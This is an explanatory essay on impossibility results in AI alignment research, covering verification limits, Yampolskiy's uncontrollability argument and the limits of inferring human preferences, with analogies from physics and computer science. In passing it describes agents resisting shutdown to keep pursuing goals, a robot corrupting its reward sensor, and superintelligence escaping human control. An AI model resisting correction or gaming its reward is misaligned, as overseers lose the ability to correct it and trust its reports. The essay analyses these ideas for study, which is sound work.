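# Impossibility arguments in alignment research and how AI assistants should weigh them

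## What is an impossibility result, and what is claimed about alignment?

An impossibility result, also called a no-go theorem, is a theorem that no object, method or procedure of a stated kind meets a stated set of requirements. The best-known examples are Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Researchers now offer such results about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want. An impossibility argument combines such a theorem with a claim about real AI systems that someone draws from it. The theorem and the claim need separate checks because the claim may not follow from the theorem, even if the proof is correct.

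### Alignment, and the four tasks in dispute

In 1960, before alignment was a field, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions and values may be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes five possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Großmann (2026) takes up this distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. These targets can conflict in ordinary cases. If someone tells an AI travel agent to book the cheapest flight to a funeral, and that flight lands a day late,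 an agent that follows the instruction defeats the intention. "Alignment is impossible" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker says which target and which systems they mean.

Most of the claims concern one of four tasks. One is specifying values, which means putting what people want into a form a machine can pursue, either by writing it down or by having the machine learn it. Sceptics hold that behaviour does not reveal what people want, that a measurable stand-in for what they want fails when a machine optimises for it strongly, or that no rule can fairly combine the values of many people.

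Another is keeping an agent corrigible, which means that it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. This is difficult because switching an agent off would make it worse at achieving almost any goal it might have, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A modern neural network contains billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person. Some researchers argue that no explanation of such a network can be both fully accurate and simple enough for a human to follow.

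The last task is verification, which means showing that a system will follow a rule in every situation. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that would break the rule, and complete if it never rejects one that would follow it. The usual claim is that no verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs.

### The terms that the theorems use

A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. "Stop at red, drive on at green" is a policy for a simple self-driving car. A reward function scores actions or outcomes, and designers train an agent to maximise it. For example, a delivery robot might earn one point for each parcel it delivers and lose ten for each one it breaks.

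Nobody can write such a function by hand for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. In its standard form, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. If the raters keep choosing the shorter of two summaries, the chatbot learns to write short summaries, whether or not the raters cared about brevity.

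In the theory of computation, a yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every possible input. The standard example is Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. One example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. A computer can solve this by trying every split, but 60 numbers allow more than 500 quadrillion splits. NP-hardness is a much weaker obstacle than undecidability. It also leaves many particular cases easy; for example, a list with an odd total has no such split.

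Most theorems in this field are worst-case claims, which show that a hard case exists but not how common such cases are. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no checker of a certain kind can clear all safe programs. It describes the theorem as a worst-case statement and separately measures how often the obstruction occurs. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

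Worst-case claims should still be taken seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which optimises average performance, with alignment research, which has to bound the worst outcomes, including some that an adversary may be trying to cause. Someone looking for a case that never turns up at random may find it quickly.

### The logical form

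Stripped down, every impossibility result has the same form:

*No X of class C meets all of the requirements R1, R2, …, Rn.*

Each X in the class C fails at least one requirement, though different Xs may fail different ones. The theorem does not rule out anything outside C, or anything that meets only some of the requirements.

Angle trisection shows how much depends on this. The Greeks looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none exists. Each step with those tools amounts to solving at most a quadratic equation. Trisecting a 60-degree angle requires a root of the cubic equation 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no sequence of quadratics produces one. Here C is the class of compass-and-straightedge constructions, and the requirements are that the construction be exact (R1) and work for every angle (R2).

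A relaxation is a weaker requirement or an added assumption under which an impossibility result no longer applies. If C is changed to allow two marks on the straightedge, trisection becomes possible, as Archimedes knew. Folding paper also works. If the tools stay the same but R1 is dropped, repeated halving gives a quarter of the angle, plus a sixteenth, plus a sixty-fourth and so on, a sum that comes as close to a third as needed. If R2 is dropped instead, a right angle can be trisected exactly. Wantzel's theorem remains true in all these cases, but a carpenter who needs a third of an angle can use one of these methods.

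A theorem about AI advice has the same build. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model a defender and an attacker who play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, the attacker at least as much as the defender, and an AI without such limits gives advice. They state three requirements:

- R1: the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
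- R2: in at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
- R3: the advice is public, because the AI cannot tell who is asking.

The three cannot all hold. If the advice is public and lets the defender find her best strategy, the attacker can use it to find her best strategy too. In nearly all such games, he can then find his own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations, so R2 fails.

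Any two of the requirements can hold, provided that the attacker could not have found his strategy unaided. The AI can advise the defender privately (giving up R3), publish everything (giving up R2) or stay silent (giving up R1). Mattsson and colleagues see this as one use of such a theorem, because it lets designers think "axiom by axiom" about what to sacrifice. Most of their own suggestions target R3, for instance vetting users or asking follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker. The theorem does not show how much helpfulness an AI would have to give up to do no harm, which is probably the more pressing question for a developer.

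### Four statements that sound alike

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from sliding between statements that differ in strength.

Calling something *impossible*, without qualification, means that no method in the class can do it, even in the case at hand. For example, no one can trisect a 60-degree angle exactly using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

*Impossible in general* is a weaker claim. It means that no single method handles every case, though any given case may be trivial. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but a program that only prints "hello" clearly does.

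*Impossible to guarantee* describes a limit on what anyone can establish, and the property itself may still hold. Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook that demands checkable evidence and never approves an unsafe program must leave some safe programs unapproved.

The claim that alignment is *not yet achieved* does not require a theorem, and a theorem would not support it. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how general-purpose models will behave. This finding describes the state of knowledge in early 2026, which better methods could change.

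Großmann's paper defends the third of these, although its title, with the words "neither solvable", sounds like the first. The paper grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. This is a serious thesis, but much more modest than the title suggests.

### A survey of the field

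The standard reference is *Impossibility Results in AI*, by the computer scientists Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, first posted in 2021 and published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. They gathered the impossibility theorems that bear on AI and sorted them by mechanism, meaning the kind of reason something is impossible. There are five mechanisms, and each has an example in alignment.

| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Example from alignment |
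|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Assuming that the thing exists leads to a contradiction | A perfect safety checker for all programs would also solve Turing's halting problem |
| Indistinguishability | Two different situations look the same from where the observer stands | Two people with different wants, and different flaws in their planning, can behave identically |
| Induction | A finite amount of experience does not settle new cases | A model that passes a million tests may still fail on an input that nobody tried |
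| Tradeoffs | Meeting one requirement means giving up some of another | No single objective satisfies every reasonable demand of people who disagree |
| Intractability | A correct method exists but takes too much time or memory | Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which puts it among the NP-hard problems |

Sorting impossibility results by mechanism is more useful than sorting them by topic, because knowing the mechanism helps identify which assumption to relax. If a result holds because two situations look alike, new information may distinguish them. For example, one can ask people what they want as well as watch them. If a problem is intractable in general, it may be tractable for smaller systems or for systems designed from the start to be easy to check. If the result is a tradeoff, no discovery will resolve it, and somebody has to choose.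 Deductive results are the hardest to get around, because extra data and faster computers cannot remove a contradiction, but they too apply only to a particular class of methods or systems. The halting problem, for example, does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know" or one that handles only programs of a restricted form.

Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful about how strong these results are than many who cite them. In their survey's table of results, they mark several well-known claims as unproved, or as proved only under narrow conditions. They found that certain theorems are too specific to apply widely, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Their main conclusion about the deductive results is that these rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. A system could still be secure, and there could even be strong evidence that it is.

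The material is uneven. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a shorter list that Brcic published for general readers, has seven entries, five of which rest at least partly on Yampolskiy's own papers. One of the five, "uncontrollability", is the claim that humanity cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. This wording does not specify the class C of control methods that the claim covers, and "safely in control" is not yet a requirement that anyone could test. The claim may be true, but as worded it is a thesis about the future and not a theorem.

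The entry on inferring preferences is a different kind of claim. According to it, observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate what the agent wants from how it plans, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. Because the claim specifies the method, the evidence and the goal, a reader can see what might get around it, such as another kind of evidence or a further assumption about how people plan.

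The same list includes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. He thinks impossibility proofs are useful because they show where to attack a problem. If someone proves that no X can solve a problem, he advises looking hard at methods outside X. But he is troubled that such proofs "often are not very careful about X".

The number of such proofs has grown quickly since the survey came out. *The Alignment Trap* and *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* appeared in 2025. The papers by Pérez-Acle, Großmann and Mattsson's group appeared in 2026, as did *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*.

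## How can a valid theorem fail to support the conclusion drawn from it?

An inference from a theorem to a claim about the world tends to fail in one of six ways. In each row of this table, the statement on the left can be true while the one on the right is false.

| What the theorem shows | What someone concludes |
|---|---|
| No method works for every system of some kind | No method works for the system we are building |
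| Nothing meets the requirement perfectly | Nothing meets it well enough |
| A bad case exists | Bad cases are common |
| Nothing fits the formal definition | Nothing fits the ordinary word |
| The result follows from certain assumptions | The result holds even where an assumption is false |
| The proof covers AI, along with things people already manage | People cannot manage AI |

Further facts sometimes justify the step from the theorem to the conclusion, such as the presence of an attacker looking for the rare bad case. The theorem does not contain those facts, so whoever makes the argument has to supply them. Cases from other fields are useful for learning to spot missing facts, since most are easier to judge than disputes about alignment.

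### Von Neumann and hidden variables

For most measurements, quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of the possible results. Some physicists suspected that facts missing from the theory, known as hidden variables, settle each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists believed ruled them out.

*Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) lists the four assumptions in von Neumann's proof. Two of them match each physical quantity to a mathematical object called an operator, and each sum of quantities to the sum of their operators. Another gives every quantity an average value over a large collection of systems. The problem is the remaining assumption, that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even for quantities that nobody can measure together. From all four, von Neumann derived the standard formula for quantum averages.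 He then showed that no collection obeying this formula gives a definite result for every measurement.

Electron spin shows what is wrong with von Neumann's assumption. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1. The operator for the sum of the two quantities has possible values ±√2, or about ±1.41. If a physicist prepares many electrons with their spin along the diagonal between the axes, the average is about 0.71 on each axis and 1.41 for the sum, so the averages add up. The individual values cannot, because two numbers that are each +1 or −1 never add up to ±1.41. If hidden variables fixed every result, electrons with the same hidden variables would all give the same value for each quantity, and that value would also be the average. Von Neumann's assumption would then require the individual values to add up, which is impossible.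 Quantum mechanics requires the averages to add up only for the whole mixture of electrons, whatever their hidden variables.

The philosopher Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935, but according to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored it for nearly 30 years. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, which the proof had supposedly ruled out. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) reports that the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker also had doubts about the same assumption in 1961. The physicist John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, made the objection famous in 1966.

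Dennis Dieks disputes this account in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). He argues that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit a quantum framework. On this reading, the assumption about averages merely defines what a "sum" means for quantities that nobody can measure together. Mermin and Schack reply that the assumption about operators already defines such sums, so the assumption about averages is a further claim that can be false. Either way, the physicists who cited the proof against every possible hidden-variable theory were wrong.

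Bell gave a better proof of his own, which requires averages to add up only for quantities that can be measured together. His most famous theorem, from 1964, shows that no theory in which hidden variables act locally can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, provided that experimenters choose what to measure independently of the hidden variables. Acting locally means that a measurement in one place cannot instantly affect a result somewhere else. The theorem has stood, and experiments since the 1970s have agreed with quantum mechanics. The theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, which lets distant particles influence each other instantly, but many physicists are unwilling to accept such influence.

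### Agreement among computers

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether to enter a transfer. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one of the computers might crash.

The model makes the task easier in some ways, since every message arrives intact and exactly once, no computer sends false messages, and it is enough for some computer to decide eventually. But the computers have no synchronised clocks, a message can take any length of time, no computer can detect another's crash, and each follows a deterministic program, with no random choices. So if one computer goes silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow.

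The proof shows how the computers can stay undecided forever. Call a state "open" if the computers could still end up with either answer.

1. At least one starting state is open. Suppose instead that the starting inputs always settle the answer. Take a set of inputs that leads to "no" and change it, one computer at a time, into a set that leads to "yes". At some point, changing a single computer's input flips the answer. But if that computer crashes before doing anything, the others see no difference between the two starts and have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
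2. From any open state, and for any message waiting for delivery, there is some order of events that delivers the message and leaves the state open.
3. Repeating the second step for each computer in turn, always with its oldest message, produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no computer decides.

"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" does not show that banks cannot keep their records in step, though its title might suggest so. The proof relies on a run that never reaches agreement, and this worst case needs events to happen in exactly the wrong order forever. Real computers also have clocks, which the theorem's model leaves out, and a bank might accept a protocol that is almost certain to finish. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They called for models with realistic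 timing and for weaker requirements, such as finishing with probability 1.

Both relaxations make agreement possible. In 1983, after the theorem was first announced, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which computers that cannot agree toss coins until enough of them match. Other protocols, including ones that many databases now use, rely on timing. If a computer takes too long to respond, the others continue without it.

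Both relaxations have drawbacks. Ben-Or's protocol has no fixed time limit and can be very slow if many computers might fail. Paxos, a protocol that relies on timing, never lets two computers settle on different answers, but it can stall for as long as messages keep arriving late. Engineers can choose which of these problems to accept, but the theorem implies that they cannot avoid all of them.

### Hiding how a program works

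Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same job but nobody can tell how. A company might do this to sell a program without revealing its method. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that one strong form of obfuscation, which they called a "virtual black box", is impossible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) gives the full version. This form requires that anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they can also work out just by running the program on inputs of their choice.

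The core of the proof uses two programs. The first returns a secret reply if it receives a certain password, and zero otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on the password and reports whether the secret reply comes back. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed the first to the second and get a "yes". Someone who can only run the programs will almost certainly never guess the password, so the first program looks to them like one that always returns zero, and they have no code to feed to the second. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that people can't learn just by running the programs. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

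This rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but not one that works for most of the programs people care about. It also leaves open other definitions of "unintelligible". Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and proposed two weaker definitions for others to study. In a forum post also titled *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, sl956 went further and presented the paper as mathematical proof that software alone cannot protect copyrighted files on a user's PC. The theorem does not prove this, though it may still be true. Amit Sahai, one of Barak's co-authors, has said that attackers typically break real-world obfuscators within hours of release.

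The theorem also still holds under small changes to the definition, so its contrived example is not a good reason to dismiss it. Barak and colleagues extended it to obfuscators that only roughly preserve what a program does and, under standard assumptions, to very simple kinds of circuit. They also built encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with that key.

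A bigger change to the definition avoided the impossibility result. One of the two weaker definitions, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), requires only that if two programs of the same size do the same job, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) explains why this is useful. Suppose a banking program has a password written in its code. If some other program could do the same job while keeping the password hidden, then iO has to hide the password in the first program too, because otherwise people could tell the two obfuscated versions apart.

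Sahai and five colleagues proposed a way to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2013, but within a few years other researchers had broken the tool it depended on. Later candidates also failed. When Aayush Jain gave a talk on iO in Japan in 2018, a listener said, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" No theorem had shown that iO was impossible, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. The earlier tool for computing with hidden values leaked information, so they used a version that hides only some of the values.

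The construction is secure only if four mathematical assumptions hold. They are widely studied but unproved, and a full-scale quantum computer would break one of them. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, point out that in all the general constructions known when they wrote, the security guarantee gets exponentially weaker as the program's input gets longer. The main open question in the area is whether any iO can resist quantum computers, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. iO is also not yet practical. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that in June 2026 Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, conceded that a secure and usable version was still out of reach.

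### Why famous cases give no base rate

Stories like these make impossibility arguments seem to fail more often than they do. People retell them because somebody found a way around the result, or found an error in what others had concluded from it. When engineers believe a theorem and work on something else, nobody writes about it. Turing's theorem on the halting problem has stood since 1936, and every tool for checking programs works within it and accepts some limitation, such as rejecting good programs or missing bad ones.

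The three famous cases above show where to look for a gap between a theorem and its conclusion, but not how likely a new argument is to have one. Even these three have little in common. The broad reading of von Neumann's proof lasted for decades. Fischer and colleagues corrected the broad reading of their theorem in the paper itself. The obfuscation theorem came with a suggested way around it, which took 19 years to work out. To estimate how often impossibility arguments fail, someone would need to list them before anyone knew how they would turn out, then score each conclusion separately from its theorem.

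### Yampolskiy's argument that AI is uncontrollable

Uncontrollability, one of the claims on Brcic's list, has a proof. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

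The proof is about explicit control. Suppose someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" It can only obey by disobeying, so it fails to follow an order whatever it does, and explicit control cannot be complete. Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is informal: an AI that acts on what wiser future people would want is not under the control of people today. He treats the other two kinds as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version, keeps the whole argument.

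In the 2021 survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this proof is weak because it covers only explicit control and works just as well for any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being. It even rules out self-control. Their table lists the result as proved "under degenerate conditions".

The argument proves too much, because it would also show that a sergeant can't control a recruit. The order "Disobey!" creates the same paradox for the recruit, yet armies still function. The proof also defines "control" more strictly than people ordinarily do. It requires every order to be carried out, including orders that contradict themselves, and nobody needs that from a recruit or a machine. An AI that replied "that order makes no sense" and waited for a better one would be under control in any sense that matters.

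AI may still be uncontrollable in a way that recruits are not, but the reason would have to be some difference between them, and the paradox does not depend on any such difference.

In his best reply, Yampolskiy points to a difference between humans and superintelligence. He accepts the comparison between them, and even argues that the uncontrollability of AI follows from the problem of controlling people. But he sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He also argues that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity might not survive a disobedient superintelligence the way an army can survive a disobedient recruit. He deliberately chose the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects that people will eventually have to face it and may get only one chance.

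This argument is far better than the paradox and works without it, but it is not a theorem. It depends on claims about what intelligence makes possible and what people will build. To support the first, Yampolskiy relies mostly on the lack of evidence to the contrary and puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. That may be a good reason not to build such a system, but it does not prove that nobody could control one.

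Proving that the hardest system can't be controlled also doesn't rule out controlling easier ones. Yampolskiy is right that a method able to control a self-improving superintelligence could handle easier systems too, but even if every method failed on the superintelligence, some might still work on those systems. He himself calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable.

The claim about partial safety is also hard to reconcile with the end of his paper, where he writes that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts" and that this is much better than doing nothing. If so, partial safety is worth having, and a proof that perfect control is impossible does not show how much control people can get or whether it would be enough.

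## Can a machine infer what people want from what they do?

Some researchers have tried to have machines work out a reward function by watching people, instead of writing one by hand themselves. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, starts with a policy, such as the way someone drives, and searches for the reward function behind it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function.

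To infer what people want from what they do, a machine needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Most algorithms use one of three, as Skalse and Abate explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The simplest is optimality, the assumption that people always take the best action available. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes worse ones rarer. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β sets how consistently the person chooses better actions. If cake is worth one point more than fruit and β is 1, a person choosing between them takes cake about 73 per cent of the time. Under the third assumption, maximal causal entropy, people pursue reward while keeping their choices as random as they can.

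A reward function is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. Strictly speaking, no behaviour does this, because doubling every reward leaves the same policy best, but this is harmless because the ranking of policies stays the same. A more serious ambiguity arises because behaviour also depends on what people expect to happen and how much they care about the future. Economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one solution, a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, provided the observer already knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

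### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer does not know how a person's wants lead to actions. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

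Suppose Mara takes a slice whenever there is cake in the office kitchen, and otherwise makes tea. Here are three pairs that explain this behavior.

| Reading | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Mara is rational and likes cake | Take the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Mara is anti-rational and hates cake | Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
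| Mara is indifferent and acts by rote | Take cake if there is any, otherwise make tea, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

All three pairs predict Mara's behaviour perfectly, and the paper's Lemma 6 shows that every policy has three like them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. If Mara misreads the timetable every Friday and misses her bus, the first pair's reward function gives her a point for missing it. A friend might say that Mara would like to eat less sugar but can't resist, and that explanation fits her behaviour too.

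Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So for any goal someone proposes as Mara's real one, there is a planner that would produce her behaviour from it.

Watching Mara for longer, or in a second environment, would not help, because the theorem already assumes the machine knows what she would do in every situation.

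### Why simplicity does not pick out the right answer

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the anti-rational reading of Mara, which is surprising because most people would call that reading far-fetched.

The complexity of a planner and reward function pair is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the simplest pair that fits Mara's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the rote reading, those lines only need to define a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

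A similar trick works on the correct pair, whatever it is. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. But the machine now infers that Mara wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic planner has to include how strongly each bias acts, and in which cases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements of that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

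These results are weaker than Theorem 1. The paper calls its two main propositions about simplicity "semi-formal", because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair. The propositions therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, which the paper defines as those in which the conversions above take little code. Given that definition, the proofs are short. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since flipping a sign or looping over the possible actions takes a line or two. The claim that the correct pair is more complex is only a conjecture, but the problem of reversed signs does not depend on it. The table in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists "limits on preference deduction" as proved, which is right for Theorem 1 but too strong for the whole paper.

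### The cost of guessing wrong

A machine that cannot tell what a person wants might still try to limit the damage. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well this can work. In their model, a machine sees a reward that may differ from the true one. For example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it a perfect score. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the machine earns than the best policy would.

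Their theorem covers the case where the difference between observed and true reward could be anything at all. Whatever the machine does, its worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could suffer. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image:

1. Let the true reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the machine still sees the same numbers.
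2. The machine cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other.
3. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The machine's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the best policy earns t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the world in which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

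Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted signal of what the person wants. For example, a robot must either put cake out for Mara or hide it, and it scores one point if it does what she wants. If it always puts the cake out, it loses the point if she hates cake. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average whether or not she hates it, and no policy has a better worst case. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that learn from someone's past. If two possible worlds would leave identical records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are.

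Everitt and colleagues call their theorem "not surprising", since it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. They then looked for assumptions that would make the problem solvable. Limiting the number of faulty situations is not enough, because a robot that can learn about the shower only while standing in it cannot discover the fault, and its regret can still come close to the maximum. Other sources of information about the shower, such as a supervisor's reports or stories about how people live, can solve this. If at most q situations give false readings and the robot has more than 2q separate readings of each situation, it can learn the true reward everywhere by majority vote.

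This solution works better for broken sensors than for biased people. If Mara's weakness for cake affects her in every kitchen, a majority vote over kitchens will give the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues suggest that irrational supervisors probably require different assumptions.

### Adding something to behaviour

Theorem 1 applies to people as well as machines, yet Mara's friends have a fair idea of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and rightly conclude that because people often agree about one another's wants and lapses, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a small set of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine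 infer the rest.

Asking Mara what she wants helps, but the machine still needs an assumption to interpret her answer. Speech is also behavior, so a machine without assumptions could read "I'm trying to cut down" as coming from someone who always says the opposite of what she means. Her answer becomes evidence only if the machine assumes that people are usually sincere and know their own minds. This assumption is mild and much easier to defend than a full theory of human irrationality.

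An observer could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may be calling because she wants his money and thinks her cards are stronger, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his cards are stronger. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from the code whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's confident manner. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and a human brain has no labels.

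A machine can also learn the link between wants and behaviour from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites both theorems and responds by training a model on behaviour paired with known rewards. For example, a researcher could tell people which object to fetch and record how clumsily they do it. The model needs no theory of clumsiness. It did almost as well as possible on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method requires people to behave the same way after training as they did during it. Somebody must also know the true rewards in the examples, which is much harder for what Mara wants from life than for fetching objects.

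### Assumptions that are nearly right

Any workable set of assumptions about people will be slightly wrong, and Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that the harm from a small error depends on the assumption. If a machine assumes that people act optimally, any departure from that can make it infer the wrong preferences. If it makes the Boltzmann assumption instead, it still learns which policies are best, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Mara may not meet that condition. If she wants to eat less sugar but takes the cake seven times out of ten, the machine will conclude that she wants cake, and more data will strengthen that conclusion.

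An observer can learn from a person's mistakes only if they follow a known pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what they like. If the observer knows only that the person does nearly as well as possible in the long run, it can infer their favourite action in each situation but generally not how the other actions compare. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, the observer can estimate the whole reward function. Forced choices can also mislead an observer. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), someone who must repeatedly choose between two things they cannot compare may pick each some of the time. A machine would mistake this for irrationality, even if the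 person is fully rational.

Researchers disagree about how bad small errors are in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result is that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the machine assumes but whose reward function it gets badly wrong. This person's behaviour differs from the machine's assumptions at exactly the actions it observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The optimistic result assumes, roughly, that if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose it over vanilla, making it even more rewarding never leads them back to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.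 Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their experiments, some with human players of a lunar landing game, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors.

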